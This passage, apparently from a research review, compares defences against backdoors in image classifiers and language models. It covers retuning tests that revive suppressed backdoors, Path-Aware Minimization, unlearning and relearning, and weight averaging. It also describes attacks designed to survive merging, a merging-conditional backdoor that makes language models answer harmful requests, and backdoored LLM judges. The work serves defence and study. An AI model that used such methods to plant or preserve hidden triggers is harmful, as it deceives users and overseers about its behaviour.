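|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| ANP | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| FST | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
| BTI | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |
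| True trigger | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| PAM | 1.1 → 3.9 | 1.7 → 2.7 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 4.9 → 8.3 |

Before retuning, the defence in every row appears to have worked. Afterwards, the four ordinary defences have lost most of their effect. Min and colleagues report that ANP and FST, two of the leading defences, regained about 82% and 85% ASR on average. In the starkest case, the blended noise, retuning with a single triggered image among 1,000 raised the FST model's ASR from 0.8% to 99.9%. Clean accuracy did not reveal the backdoor's return. For the patch after FST, it was 93.9% both before and after retuning.

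The toy classifier with the score g(x) + v·s(x) suggests how this can happen. A defence can lower ASR by bringing v close to zero while leaving the trigger detector s(x) intact. During retuning, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to v is

−(1 − p)·s(x),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's label. On a triggered image s(x) = 1 and p is small, so the gradient is close to its largest possible size and v grows quickly. On a clean image s(x) = 0, so the clean images in the retuning set do nothing to hold v down. A network that never had the backdoor has no detector, and five passes through a few triggered images are rarely enough to build one. Real networks are messier than this, but the sketch fits the gap between the purified and clean rows.

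Whether a backdoor was suppressed or removed can differ between two models that went through the same defence. After I-BAU, a defence based on adversarial training, a patch backdoor's success rate returned to 100% in the 18-layer network but only to 18% in a 50-layer one. When attackers poisoned only 1% of the training images, the blended-noise backdoor's success rate stayed below 1% after ANP and retuning, lower than in the clean control.

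The test requires the trigger, so it is useful to researchers who planted the backdoor themselves but not to a user who suspects a downloaded model. It still reflects a real risk, since a few triggered examples could end up in data that someone later uses for fine-tuning. Min and colleagues also found that specially crafted inputs could reactivate the backdoor in many purified models without any change to the weights.

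### Where the backdoor returns on the straight line

To explain why training with the true trigger was the only defence that held up, Min and colleagues measured ASR along the straight line from each backdoored network (t = 0) to its purified version (t = 1). They call this line the backdoor-connected path.

The purified model's share of the weights, t, falls from 1 to 0 along the path to the backdoored model. For models purified with ordinary defences, ASR had passed 20% by the time t fell below 0.5. For models purified using the true trigger, it stayed at or below 2% until t fell below 0.2. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary defences stop too early, at weights that give a low ASR but are still close to the backdoored model's, and that a little retuning is enough to move them back.

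Their claim that the backdoored and purified models lie in different loss basins applies only to triggered inputs. They plot the error on those inputs measured against the attacker's label, which equals 100% minus ASR. On clean images, they found almost no barrier between backdoored and purified models.

Even on triggered data, the barrier is unusual. Barriers normally separate two points with low error, but here the error is near 0% at the backdoored end and near 100% at the purified end, so it cannot rise much above the purified end. The true-trigger model stands out for how far its high error extends towards the backdoored weights. Its error was still about 98% at t = 0.2, where an error proportional to t would be about 20%.

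The basins also don't explain the retuning results. Min and colleagues further interpolated linearly between the true-trigger model and the models produced by other defences. Error on triggered inputs stayed high along each path, and they conclude that all these models share one basin. Yet some of them regained nearly 100% ASR under retuning, while the true-trigger model did not. A weight-space explanation therefore has to depend on where a model sits within the basin.

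### Path-Aware Minimization

PAM tries to reach a position like that of the true-trigger model without knowing the trigger. It uses BTI to reconstruct an approximate trigger, adds this to some clean images, and gives them their correct labels. Training starts at the backdoored weights w0 and repeats four steps:

1. Find the direction from the current weights w back to the backdoored weights, d = w0 − w.
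2. Take a temporary step of fixed length ρ in that direction, to w′ = w + ρ·d/‖d‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at w′, on a batch of clean images and images with the reconstructed trigger.
4. Use this gradient to update w, and discard w′.

Ordinary training on the same images slows down once the loss at w is low, because the gradient there becomes small. At w′ the backdoor is usually more active, so the loss is higher and the gradient still pushes. Training settles only when the network also gives correct labels at a distance ρ back towards w0. (At the very first step w equals w0, so d is zero and the direction is undefined. Until w has moved further than ρ, the temporary point also lies beyond w0, not between the two models.)

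The direction of the temporary step seems to matter. Like PAM, FT-SAM takes its gradient at a shifted point, but it shifts towards higher loss rather than towards the backdoored weights. When Min and colleagues combined FT-SAM with BTI's reconstructed triggers, ASR after retuning was at least 92% for all four backdoors, compared with at most 8.3% for PAM.

Min and colleagues report that PAM's average ASR after retuning was below 4.5% across three datasets. The mean over the six combinations of dataset, architecture and poisoning rate in their main results is about 4.4%. But the averages ran from 3.7% to 5.0% on CIFAR-10, and were 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ASR for the sample-specific trigger was 14.3%. Clean networks given the same retuning averaged 1.4% on that dataset, and 2.7% for that trigger, so by the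 definition above, PAM had not fully removed the sample-specific backdoor. PAM also lowered clean accuracy by about five points on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with about two on CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network and 5% poisoning.

A larger step length ρ lowers ASR after retuning but also reduces clean accuracy. For the blended noise on CIFAR-10, ASR after retuning was 33.3% with ρ = 0.1, 10.1% with 0.3, 2.7% with 0.5 and 0.3% with 0.9, while clean accuracy before retuning fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the attacks and 0.9 for the other two in their main CIFAR-10 results. Because a user does not know which attack they face, Min and colleagues suggest picking ρ to keep clean accuracy above a threshold, such as 92%.

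### A retest with harder triggers

PAM did much worse in a later comparison by another group. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied the retuning test to ten backdoors in an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. It also tested the group's own defence, BI-BAU, which trains on images altered to resemble what the backdoor responds to without changing what they depict. The table gives ASR before and after retuning for three of the triggers, then the average over all ten.

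| Defence | Patch | Simulated reflection | Wavy stripes | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 3.0 → 96.9 | 3.1 → 88.5 | 35.2 → 88.1 | 10.8 → 77.7 |
| ANP | 0.6 → 3.6 | 0.7 → 75.0 | 12.0 → 71.2 | 17.1 → 51.4 |
| PAM | 0.0 → 58.1 | 6.7 → 82.5 | 4.0 → 69.6 | 12.9 → 45.2 |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | 2.7 → 3.6 | 1.4 → 11.6 | 0.5 → 33.8 | 3.9 → 12.5 |
| True trigger | 0.1 → 0.0 | 2.6 → 70.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 10.0 |

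SAU was one of the strongest defences in Peng and colleagues' 2025 comparison, but here it left the highest average after retuning of the defences in the table. Zhu and colleagues attribute PAM's failures to triggers, such as reflections and stripes, whose features overlap with those of ordinary images, because BTI reconstructs these poorly. That does not explain the result for the patch, which they list among the attacks PAM handles well. Their figure for it is 58.1%, while Min and colleagues found 3.9%. ANP's figure was 3.6%, down from 100% in the earlier test. Differences this large for the simplest trigger suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how each group trained the network, applied the defence and ran the retuning.

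The reflection trigger also raises a question about the benchmark, because training with the true trigger cut its ASR to 2.6%, but retuning restored it to 70.8%. Part of the backdoor may survive even this training, or any network may learn the reflection quickly from a few examples. Retuning a clean network on the same images would show which explanation is right. Zhu and colleagues report that clean models are resilient in general, but their results for individual triggers include no clean control.

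They also measured how much of a backdoor remains in the network by comparing a purified model's internal activity on triggered images with that of the backdoored model. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more of the backdoor remains. For the patch, BI-BAU scored 0.15, SAU 0.17 and ANP 0.62. After retuning, the ASR was 3.6% for both BI-BAU and ANP but 96.9% for SAU. A model can thus show little of the backdoor in its internal activity and still relearn it almost completely, so neither measurement can replace the other.

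BI-BAU did best of the practical defences, but reduced average clean accuracy from 90.3% to 84.2%. When it was applied to a vision transformer, the average ASR rose from 5.4% to 19.3% after retuning, and the ASR for the patch reached 55%.

### Whether distance causes the resistance

Min and colleagues attribute a purified model's resistance to retuning to its distance from the backdoored model along the line. The comparison with the true-trigger model cannot establish this, because that model also learned the correct labels for triggered inputs, which could produce both the resistance and the flatter curve. The variable t also measures only the proportion of the line covered, so two purified models could have identical curves even if one were five times further from the backdoored weights than the other.

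Reordering the neurons of a purified model with a suppressed backdoor does not change how fast retuning restores the backdoor. Because of permutation symmetry, gradient descent makes the same updates to the reordered network as to the original, but permuted. The reordered copy can still be far from the backdoored model, like the reordered copies in TSC. The backdoor would then probably stop working close to the backdoored end of the line between the two models, so on the plot the copy would look like a model from which the backdoor had been removed.

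This kind of distance is artificial. In practice, it matters whether training that moves the weights further also makes a model more resistant. PAM offers some evidence that it does, since a larger ρ both extended the region of low ASR on the line and improved resistance. But ρ also changes which gradients the network trains on, so the improvement may not come from the distance itself.

Research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget chosen examples, provides a more direct test. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues had image classifiers unlearn 500 CIFAR-10 training images. When these were unusual pictures of aeroplanes, accuracy on them fell to around 50%, about the same as for a network trained from scratch without them. For many unlearning methods, fine-tuning on only the remaining training data then restored accuracy to nearly 100%, while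 the network trained from scratch stayed at 50%. A suppressed behaviour can therefore return even when the new training data contain no example of it.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that two properties of the weights predicted resistance to relearning across the methods: the distance between the original and unlearned models, and whether loss stayed low along the straight line between them. They then added training terms that pushed the weights away from the original, and the resulting models resisted relearning much better than models from methods that change only outputs or internal representations. This is evidence that moving the weights helps cause the resistance, at least for memorised images, but it does not show that every movement of the same length would help equally.

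In language models, the raw distance that unlearning moves the weights has proved a weak guide to how much forgotten knowledge will return. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, compared 30 unlearned Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters and measured how much forgotten knowledge each regained in further training. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, a pruning method moved the weights more than 100 times as far as a fine-tuning method, yet the pruned models regained about twice as much knowledge on average.

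Chen and colleagues propose a measure of which weights moved. A weight is important for the forgotten material if it is large and its input is more active on that material than on the data the model should retain. Their score is

cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where D lists the squared changes in the weights, F their importance for the forgotten material and R their importance for the retained data. The cosine depends on the pattern of change and ignores its total size. The reasoning is that the gradient for a weight contains its input as a factor, so fine-tuning on data that leave an input inactive cannot undo a change to that weight. This protection weakens when the new data include the forgotten material.

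Across the 30 models, regained knowledge had a rank correlation of −0.78 with this score and −0.36 with distance. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less relearning. Without the models from the pruning method that Chen and colleagues built on the same principle, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The score mainly separates methods that change selected weights from methods that change nearly all of them slightly, and it ranks the second group only coarsely. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from a simplified mathematical model, in which unlearning acts mostly along the directions that relearning can reverse most easily.

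The closest evidence for backdoors is Zhu and colleagues' ablation of BI-BAU. Plain adversarial training on four backdoors gave an average ASR of 5.3%, which retuning raised to 65.7%. They then added one term that steers the altered images towards the backdoor's features and another that rewards moving the weights away from the backdoored model, especially the weights that matter on those images. With both terms, ASR after retuning fell to 6.8%, though clean accuracy also dropped by about four points. Because they added the terms together, the result does not isolate the effect of distance, but it is consistent with the view that moving the weights protects a model mainly when it changes those that carry the behaviour.

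### Language models

Min et al. and Zhu et al. both left the study of backdoors in language models to later work. The closest result in either paper is for CLIP, an image-and-caption model. CleanCLIP, a defence designed for CLIP, partly suppressed a patch backdoor, but retuning brought the attack success rate (ASR) back up to 42.7%.

Studies of backdoored language models have mostly tested whether the behaviour still appears after further training. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless coding data removed backdoors, even though the data never contradicted the triggered response. Hubinger and colleagues had found in 2024 that backdoors survived safety training. The 2025 paper gives two possible reasons for the difference: its trigger was unlike anything in the later training data, and it used a stricter test of whether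 the backdoor still worked. A strict test can make suppression look like removal, because a model that reproduces most of a long sequence but gets some of it wrong may be counted as free of the backdoor.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore one known backdoor also lowered the ASR of others that the training did not target. The paper suggests that a defender could deliberately plant a backdoor and train it away to remove an attacker's unknown one as well. This would help defenders who do not know the trigger, but suppressing a backdoor also lowers its ASR, so the proposal needs a retuning test before anyone relies on it.

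The result of a relearning test on a language model can depend on the learning rate and on how the model's weights are scaled. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) examined several methods for unlearning hazardous biology. Some slowed relearning at small learning rates, but none prevented it once the experimenters tried a wide enough range of rates. A model can therefore pass a test at a single small rate and fail at a different one. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) showed that rescaling a language model's weights without changing its function can make it relearn faster or slower, so relearning speed doesn't depend only on what the model has lost. A convincing test for a backdoored language model would need to vary these settings and apply the same range to a clean control.

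## How averaging several models weakens a backdoor

The defences described so far train the suspect model further. Averaging its weights with those of other models needs no training, clean data or knowledge of the trigger. The other models must have the same architecture and kind of output. Arora and colleagues, who proposed this defence, do not require them to be trustworthy, as long as any backdoors in them are different.

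### A simple model of dilution

A short calculation shows why averaging can work. It is an illustration, not a description of any real network. Suppose that on some triggered input, the backdoored model scores the attacker's label higher than the correct label by a, while each of the other models scores the correct label higher by b. The backdoored model has merging coefficient α, and the others share the remaining 1 − α. If averaging the weights also averages the scores, the attacker's label leads in the merged model by

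αa − (1 − α)b.

The backdoor still works on this input if the lead is positive, that is, if α > b/(a + b). In a plain average of n models, α is 1/n, so the condition becomes a/b > n − 1.

Suppose that, on an input containing the trigger, the attacker's label leads by a = 8 in the one backdoored model and the correct label leads by b = 4 in each clean model. Averaging two models, one of them backdoored, leaves the attacker's label ahead by ½·8 − ½·4 = 2, so the backdoor survives. With three models, the two labels tie. With four, the correct label leads by 1 and the backdoor fails.

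In practice, a and b vary between triggered inputs. Some inputs switch back to the correct label after one model is added to the average and others only after several, so the attack success rate (ASR) can fall gradually. On clean inputs, all the models usually favour the correct label, and so does their average. Averaging can therefore weaken a backdoor without reducing clean accuracy, but it can also weaken any useful ability that only one of the models has.

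#### When scores average and when they do not

Averaging weights averages scores exactly if each score is a linear function of the weights. For a model that fine-tuning has moved only a little from its pretrained weights, this is often a fair approximation. The score f then satisfies

f(w_pre + τ) ≈ f(w_pre) + ∇f(w_pre)·τ,

where τ is the task vector. If the merging coefficients add up to 1, the merged model's score is the same weighted mean of the separate models' scores. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, make a similar assumption, that task vectors add linearly. They say that it holds when the models are linearly connected, which depends on the model's size and the amount of pretraining. It fails for independently trained networks, whose neurons are in different orders.

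Pawlak and colleagues isolated a backdoor by subtracting the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of a backdoored model fine-tuned for the same task, and called the difference a backdoor vector. When they added increasing multiples of this vector to a clean version of CLIP, the image-and-caption model, clean accuracy stayed about the same but ASR rose sharply. The dilution model would give this pattern if the attacker's label became the highest-scoring label at about the same multiple for most triggered images. But ASR depends only on which label scores highest, so the result does not show that the scores themselves changed linearly.

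A network's layers multiply one another, which limits the approximation. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, analyse a network with two weight matrices, W1 and W2, and no activation function. If fine-tuning changes these by ΔW1 and ΔW2, the backdoor adds

W2·ΔW1 + ΔW2·W1 + ΔW2·ΔW1

to the matrix that the network applies to its input. Now average this model with an unchanged copy of the pretrained network. The first two terms shrink by a factor of α, but the last shrinks by α², because averaging reduces both of its factors. At α = ½ it falls to a quarter of its original size.

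Li and colleagues omit the last term from their analysis because it was much smaller than the others in their tests. It would matter more for a backdoor that needed both a new trigger detector in the first layer and a new response to that detector in the second. Averaging would weaken such a backdoor faster than the linear model predicts.

### Five text backdoors in BERT

In their main test, Arora and colleagues took plain averages of the six BERT classifiers mentioned earlier, one clean and five with different backdoors. All six were trained on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The table gives ASR in per cent. The fractions are the merging coefficient of each backdoored model.

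| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | With the clean model (1/2) | Five backdoored models (1/5) | All six models (1/6) | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Unusual sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Replacement by synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
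| Words typical of the attacker's label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

Averaging a backdoored model with only the clean model left attack success rates between 35% and 66%. Averaging the five backdoored models together left rates between 4% and 49%, and adding the clean model lowered each rate slightly. Clean accuracy was close to 93% in every case.

The last column shows approximately how low averaging can bring the attack success rate. SST-2 has only two labels, so whenever a model misclassifies a triggered sentence, it gives the attacker's label and the attack counts as a success. Some triggers also make sentences harder to classify. Even a clean model gave the attacker's label to 41.4% of the sentences containing words typical of that label.

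The backdoor had raised ASR for that trigger by only 40 points above the clean model's rate, and averaging all six models removed 34 of them. Without this comparison, the remaining ASR of 47.5% would suggest that the backdoor still works about half the time. The synonym trigger had a lower ASR after averaging, 32.0%, but this was still 10.5 points above the clean model's rate, the largest gap of the five triggers.

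Even an ASR equal to the clean model's would not show that averaging had removed the backdoor. In the example with a = 8 and b = 4, the correct label leads by 4 in a clean model but by only 1 in the average of four. A smaller change to the weights might therefore bring the backdoor back. Arora and colleagues did not run a retuning test on their merged models to check this.

### Whether backdoored partners are better than clean ones

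Arora and colleagues note that merging the five backdoored models worked better than merging one backdoored model with the clean one. But the larger merge also reduced each backdoor's coefficient from 1/2 to 1/5, so the result doesn't show that backdoored partners make a better defence than clean ones, though their backdoors could interfere with one another. In the dilution model, with the same values of a and b as before, the smaller coefficient alone turns a lead of 2 for the attacker's label into a lead of 1.6 for the correct one. Separating the effect of the coefficient from that of the partners would require averaging each backdoored model with four clean ones.

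In a similar experiment, they averaged each backdoored SST-2 model with up to three clean BERT models that they had trained on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews. With all three clean models, each backdoored model had a coefficient of 1/4, and the mean ASR over the five triggers was 25.6%. Averaging the five backdoored models together gave a mean ASR of 25.5%, at the smaller coefficient of 1/5. The clean models thus weakened the backdoors about as much with less dilution, even though they were trained on other datasets.

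Li and colleagues averaged pairs of SST-2 models, each with a coefficient of 1/2, using RoBERTa-large, a larger model of the same type as BERT. The rare-word backdoor had an ASR of 39.3% after averaging with a clean model. When the other model was also backdoored, the rare-word backdoor's ASR was 56.3% if the other model's trigger was an inserted sentence, 63.9% if it was an unusual sentence structure, and 74.0% if it was synonym replacement.

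Clean partners were therefore better in this test. A partner with its own backdoor may predict the correct label less confidently when a sentence contains odd words, which would make b smaller. These results cover only one trigger on one dataset, but they are evidence against the idea that backdoors help cancel one another. Backdoored partners are useful mainly because they dilute each other's backdoors while adding to the same ordinary skill.

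#### How strongly the partner opposes the attacker's label

Clean partners also differ in how much they weaken a backdoor. When Arora and colleagues averaged the model with the inserted-sentence backdoor with a single clean partner, using a coefficient of 1/2 each time, the merged model's ASR was 99.4% with the IMDB model, 72.9% with the Yelp model and 23.9% with the Amazon model. Under the dilution model, b must have been much smaller for the IMDB model than for the Amazon model.

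The length of training also matters. Arora and colleagues trained clean and backdoored models for three, six or nine passes through their data and averaged them in pairs. The attack success rate was highest, at 67.3%, when the backdoored model had nine passes and the clean one had three. Longer training probably made the backdoored model favour the attacker's label by a wider margin, while shorter training left the clean model less able to counteract it.

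Such differences matter less when more models are averaged. Arora and colleagues tested 200 random combinations of the clean model and all five backdoored ones, with each model trained for three, six or nine passes. ASR usually stayed close to the clean model's rate. They also averaged a backdoored model with each possible pair of eight sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face. They had little information about how these classifiers were trained, but ASR still fell considerably.

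Merging a backdoored model with one trained for a different task may weaken the backdoor only slightly. Pawlak and colleagues focus on merging models for the same task because backdoors are harder to preserve in those merges. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) reports that, in merges of CLIP models for different tasks, adding clean models for the backdoored task partly mitigated the backdoor.

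### Other datasets, poisoning rates and merging rules

Arora and colleagues repeated the six-model average on three more datasets. OLID contains tweets to be classified as offensive or not, AG News contains news items in four categories, and QNLI pairs questions with sentences that may or may not answer them. The table shows the mean ASR over the five triggers, in per cent.

| Dataset | Backdoored models alone | All six averaged | Clean model alone | Gap to the clean model |
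|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0 | 23.1 | 18.4 | 4.7 |
| OLID | 96.8 | 50.5 | 42.4 | 8.1 |
| AG News | 91.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| QNLI | 98.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 | 11.1 |

OLID had by far the highest ASR after averaging, but mostly because the clean model also mislabeled many of the triggered tweets. More of the backdoor seems to remain on QNLI, where ASR for the inserted sentence was 28.9% after averaging, against 11.7% for the clean model. The gap between the averaged and clean models was largest on the two datasets with the least training data (10,000 and about 12,000 examples) and smallest on AG News (108,000). Models trained on less data may shift the average less strongly away from the attacker's label, though four datasets are too few to establish this.

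The same experiments compared averaging with four other defences. Averaging had the lowest mean ASR on SST-2 and AG News. On OLID and QNLI, a method called DAN did better, with mean ASRs of 27.2% and 3.2%. DAN's ASR can fall below the clean model's because the method is meant to filter out triggered inputs instead of classifying them correctly. But in these tests DAN had to be given the number of inputs that carried a trigger, which a user would rarely know.

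The poisoning rate had little effect on ASR after averaging on SST-2. With the synonym trigger, the backdoored model alone had an ASR of 81.2% when 1% of its training data was poisoned and 97.9% when 20% was. Averaging reduced these to 26.8% and 32.0%. On QNLI, the averaged model's ASR with the same trigger was between 17% and 19% at poisoning rates up to 10%, but 31.5% at 20%, so heavier poisoning sometimes made the backdoor harder to weaken by averaging.

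The choice of merging rule also had little effect when all six models were available. Arora and colleagues tried Fisher merging, which gives more weight to the parameters that seem most important to each model, and TIES, which discards small changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should go up or down. On SST-2, the mean attack success rate was 23.5% with Fisher merging and 22.8% with TIES, against 23.1% with a plain average. The largest difference from the plain average was on OLID, where the rate with TIES was 3.3 points lower.

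TIES did worse with fewer models. In the RoBERTa-large experiment of Li and colleagues, merging the rare-word model with a clean one by TIES left an ASR of 69.2%, compared with 39.3% for a plain average. TIES averages each weight only over the models that keep a change to it in the chosen direction, so a large change made only by the backdoored model can enter the merged model with little dilution.

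### Larger language models

Arora and colleagues also tested the six-model average on Llama 2 and Mistral, two language models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned both as classifiers with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. On SST-2, attack success rates after averaging ranged from 3.2% to 37.8% for Llama 2 and from 4.7% to 38.5% for Mistral. On QNLI, they ranged from 7.4% to 41.8% for Llama 2 and from 7.5% to 32.2% for Mistral. The highest rate in each range came from the trigger made of words typical of the attacker's label. A clean BERT model also often misclassifies text containing this trigger.

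Three further tests used models fine-tuned to follow instructions, with one backdoored and one clean model in each average:

- One backdoor made a model classify texts as positive after a trigger phrase. Averaging reduced its ASR from 92% to 18%, and the clean model's rate was 15%.
- Another made a model produce a harmful string of text. ASR fell from 98.5% to 2.0%, and the clean model never produced the string.
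- A third made a model mention McDonald's more often. The share of responses that did so fell from 3.4% to 0.2%, against 0.1% for the clean model.

These averages came much closer to the clean model's rate than the two-model BERT averages did, although both used a coefficient of 1/2. For the harmful string, part of the difference may be due to the strict measure, which counts an attack as successful only if the response contains the whole string. Averaging can therefore make the attack fail by changing only a few tokens. The test of positive labels has no such requirement, and its result suggests that a was smaller relative to b in that model.

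In the second test, the averaged model did worse than the clean model at ordinary tasks but better than the backdoored one. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the clean model scored 57.0%, the averaged model 53.0% and the backdoored model 45.3%.

In a more recent test, Pawlak and colleagues averaged one backdoored CLIP model with nine clean ones fine-tuned for the same task, giving each a coefficient of 1/10. When the trigger was an ordinary fixed patch, the attack success rate (ASR) was only 0.2% on CIFAR-100 and 0.26% on ImageNet100. An attack designed to survive merging kept ASRs of 27% on CIFAR-100 and 84% on ImageNet100. Its trigger exploits weaknesses already present in the pretrained model, so averaging in the clean models does not strongly counteract it.

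*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that makes a language model answer harmful requests, but stays inactive until someone merges the model with others. Such a backdoor can appear in a plain average only if the scores do not change linearly between the models. If they did, the merged model's score would be the average of the separate models' scores, so it would favour the safe response on a triggered input whenever all the separate models did.

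### When several models share a backdoor

Averaging models that each have a different backdoor weakens every backdoor, because only one of the models contains it. Users cannot assume that models from public collections have different backdoors, since several developers may have trained on the same poisoned dataset, or one attacker may have published several models.

If k of the n models share a backdoor, their combined coefficient in a plain average is k/n. The linear model then gives the attacker's label a lead of

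(k/n)·a − (1 − k/n)·b.

Two backdoored models among six have the same effect as one among three. With a = 8 and b = 4, the backdoor works whenever more than a third of the models share it, however many models there are. Li and colleagues also say that averaging behaves as if it had fewer models when some of them share a backdoor. They report that averaging did worse than their merging method both when two models had the same trigger and when some models in a larger group shared a backdoor.

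Experiments suggest that averaging can weaken a backdoor even when every model has one, although the linear model predicts that it can't, since each model favours the attacker's label. Li and colleagues merged pairs of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. One model had a patch backdoor with an ASR of 96.3% before merging. Averaging it with a model that had a quite different backdoor reduced this to 13.7% or less, close to the clean model's 10.1%. But when the other model had been backdoored with an attack called PhysicalBA, the patch's ASR was still 39.6% after merging.

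PhysicalBA's own trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 39.5% in the same merged model. The two rates also agreed to within 0.1 percentage points under each of the three other merging methods that Li and colleagues tried, although they varied between 18% and 72% across methods. The two attacks therefore probably used nearly the same trigger. If so, sharing it made the backdoor much harder to weaken by averaging, but averaging still reduced ASR by more than half.

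Averaging could weaken a backdoor that two models both have if the backdoor depends on changes in two layers. Suppose each model has a new detector in one layer and a new response to it in another, but the two models use different neurons. Averaging halves both the detector and the response. Their effects multiply, so each model's backdoor falls to a quarter of its strength, and the two together give half the original strength. If both models use the same neurons in the same way, the average keeps the backdoor at full strength.

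Separately trained backdoors seem to partly overlap. For ordinary patch triggers in CLIP, Pawlak and colleagues found cosine similarities between backdoor vectors of 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. They also found that adding one backdoor vector to a model could raise the attack success rate of another backdoor. The effect was strong when the triggers used different patches or locations, and weaker when the backdoors had different target labels or came from different tasks.

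*BadJudge* (2025) tests averaging on language models that grade other models' answers. One Mistral judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and another chose the better of two. For each judge, 10% of the training examples were poisoned so that it would favour any answer containing a rare trigger word, apparently the same word for both. Averaging the two judges' weights equally cut the attack success rate for scoring from 93.8% to 0%. For choosing between two answers, the rate fell only from 95.0% to 58.8%, compared with 22.5% for a judge without the backdoor.

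In this test, averaging therefore stopped the attack on scores completely, but the attack on choices still often worked. The two judges had to give different kinds of output, so they may have shared the trigger but not the response to it. That could explain the result for scores, but not the one for choices. Each figure comes from only 80 test prompts.

Averaging protects least when the backdoor is already in the pretrained model. The formula for merging task vectors gives the pretrained weights a coefficient of 1, however many fine-tuned models the user combines. Fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor in some of those models, but averaging does not dilute what remains in all of them. Arora and colleagues found that averaging stopped an attack on BERT's weights that survives later fine-tuning, but their average included models that had started from the ordinary BERT, so not every model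 had the backdoor.

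## Backdoors that persist or appear after merging, and merging methods that counter them

Averaging can also fail to remove a backdoor that only one model has. In the CLIP test of Pawlak and colleagues, the backdoor that survived used a weakness of the pretrained model. For example, a small patch can make a pretrained model give most images the same label, although nobody trained it to do so. Models fine-tuned from it may share such weaknesses.

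### Backdoors that work at every merging coefficient

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary backdoors with BadMerging, a backdoor they designed to survive merging. They fine-tuned copies of CLIP for six image tasks, one of which belonged to the attacker, and merged the copies using five methods. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and chooses the class whose name has the most similar features. Fine-tuning changed only the part of CLIP that processes images.

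An ordinary patch backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% before merging. After task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.3, its ASR was 5.0% when the attacker's task was CIFAR-100 and 1.1% when it was ImageNet100. The most persistent of the four existing attacks had an ASR of 3% to 28% after merging, depending on the merging method and dataset, while BadMerging had an ASR of 96.7% to nearly 100%. Clean accuracy averaged 76.4% over the six tasks with BadMerging, compared with 76.5% for a merge of clean models.

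To explain the difference, Zhang and colleagues varied the coefficient of the attacker's task vector from 1 to 0 while leaving the other models' contributions unchanged. At 1, the features of triggered images form a tight cluster that the model assigns to the attacker's class. As the coefficient falls, the features of each image move steadily away from this cluster. With an ordinary backdoor, they end up in a position determined by the image's real content, but with BadMerging they stay in the region of the attacker's class even at 0, so the choice of coefficient hardly affects the attack.

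In the dilution model, the attacker's label leads by αa − (1 − α)b, where b is the lead of the correct label in the other models. An ordinary trigger leaves b positive, so a small enough α defeats the backdoor. With BadMerging, b is negative for most triggered images because the other models also favour the attacker's label. For those images, the attacker's label leads at every α from 0 to 1.

Three of the measurements for CIFAR-100 show how much of the attack depends on the attacker's model. Under task arithmetic, the BadMerging trigger had an ASR of:

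- 96.4% when the merge contained no CIFAR-100 model at all;
- 18.2% when it contained a CIFAR-100 model trained without the backdoor;
- 98.1% when it contained the attacker's CIFAR-100 model.

The weakness was therefore already in the pretrained model, and ordinary fine-tuning for CIFAR-100 would have repaired most of it. The attacker's model adds the ability to classify CIFAR-100 images but leaves the weakness in place. A defender who deleted the attacker's task vector would lose that ability, and the trigger would still work.

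The attack can also work on tasks that other people's models contribute. In one test, a backdoored CIFAR-100 model made the merged model label triggered pictures of cars as an Acura RL between 89% and 96% of the time. This works because all the models share CLIP's text encoder, so a class name has the same features in each. The attacker's model mattered more here, since the trigger's ASR without it was only 49% to 64%.

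### Backdoors that appear only after merging

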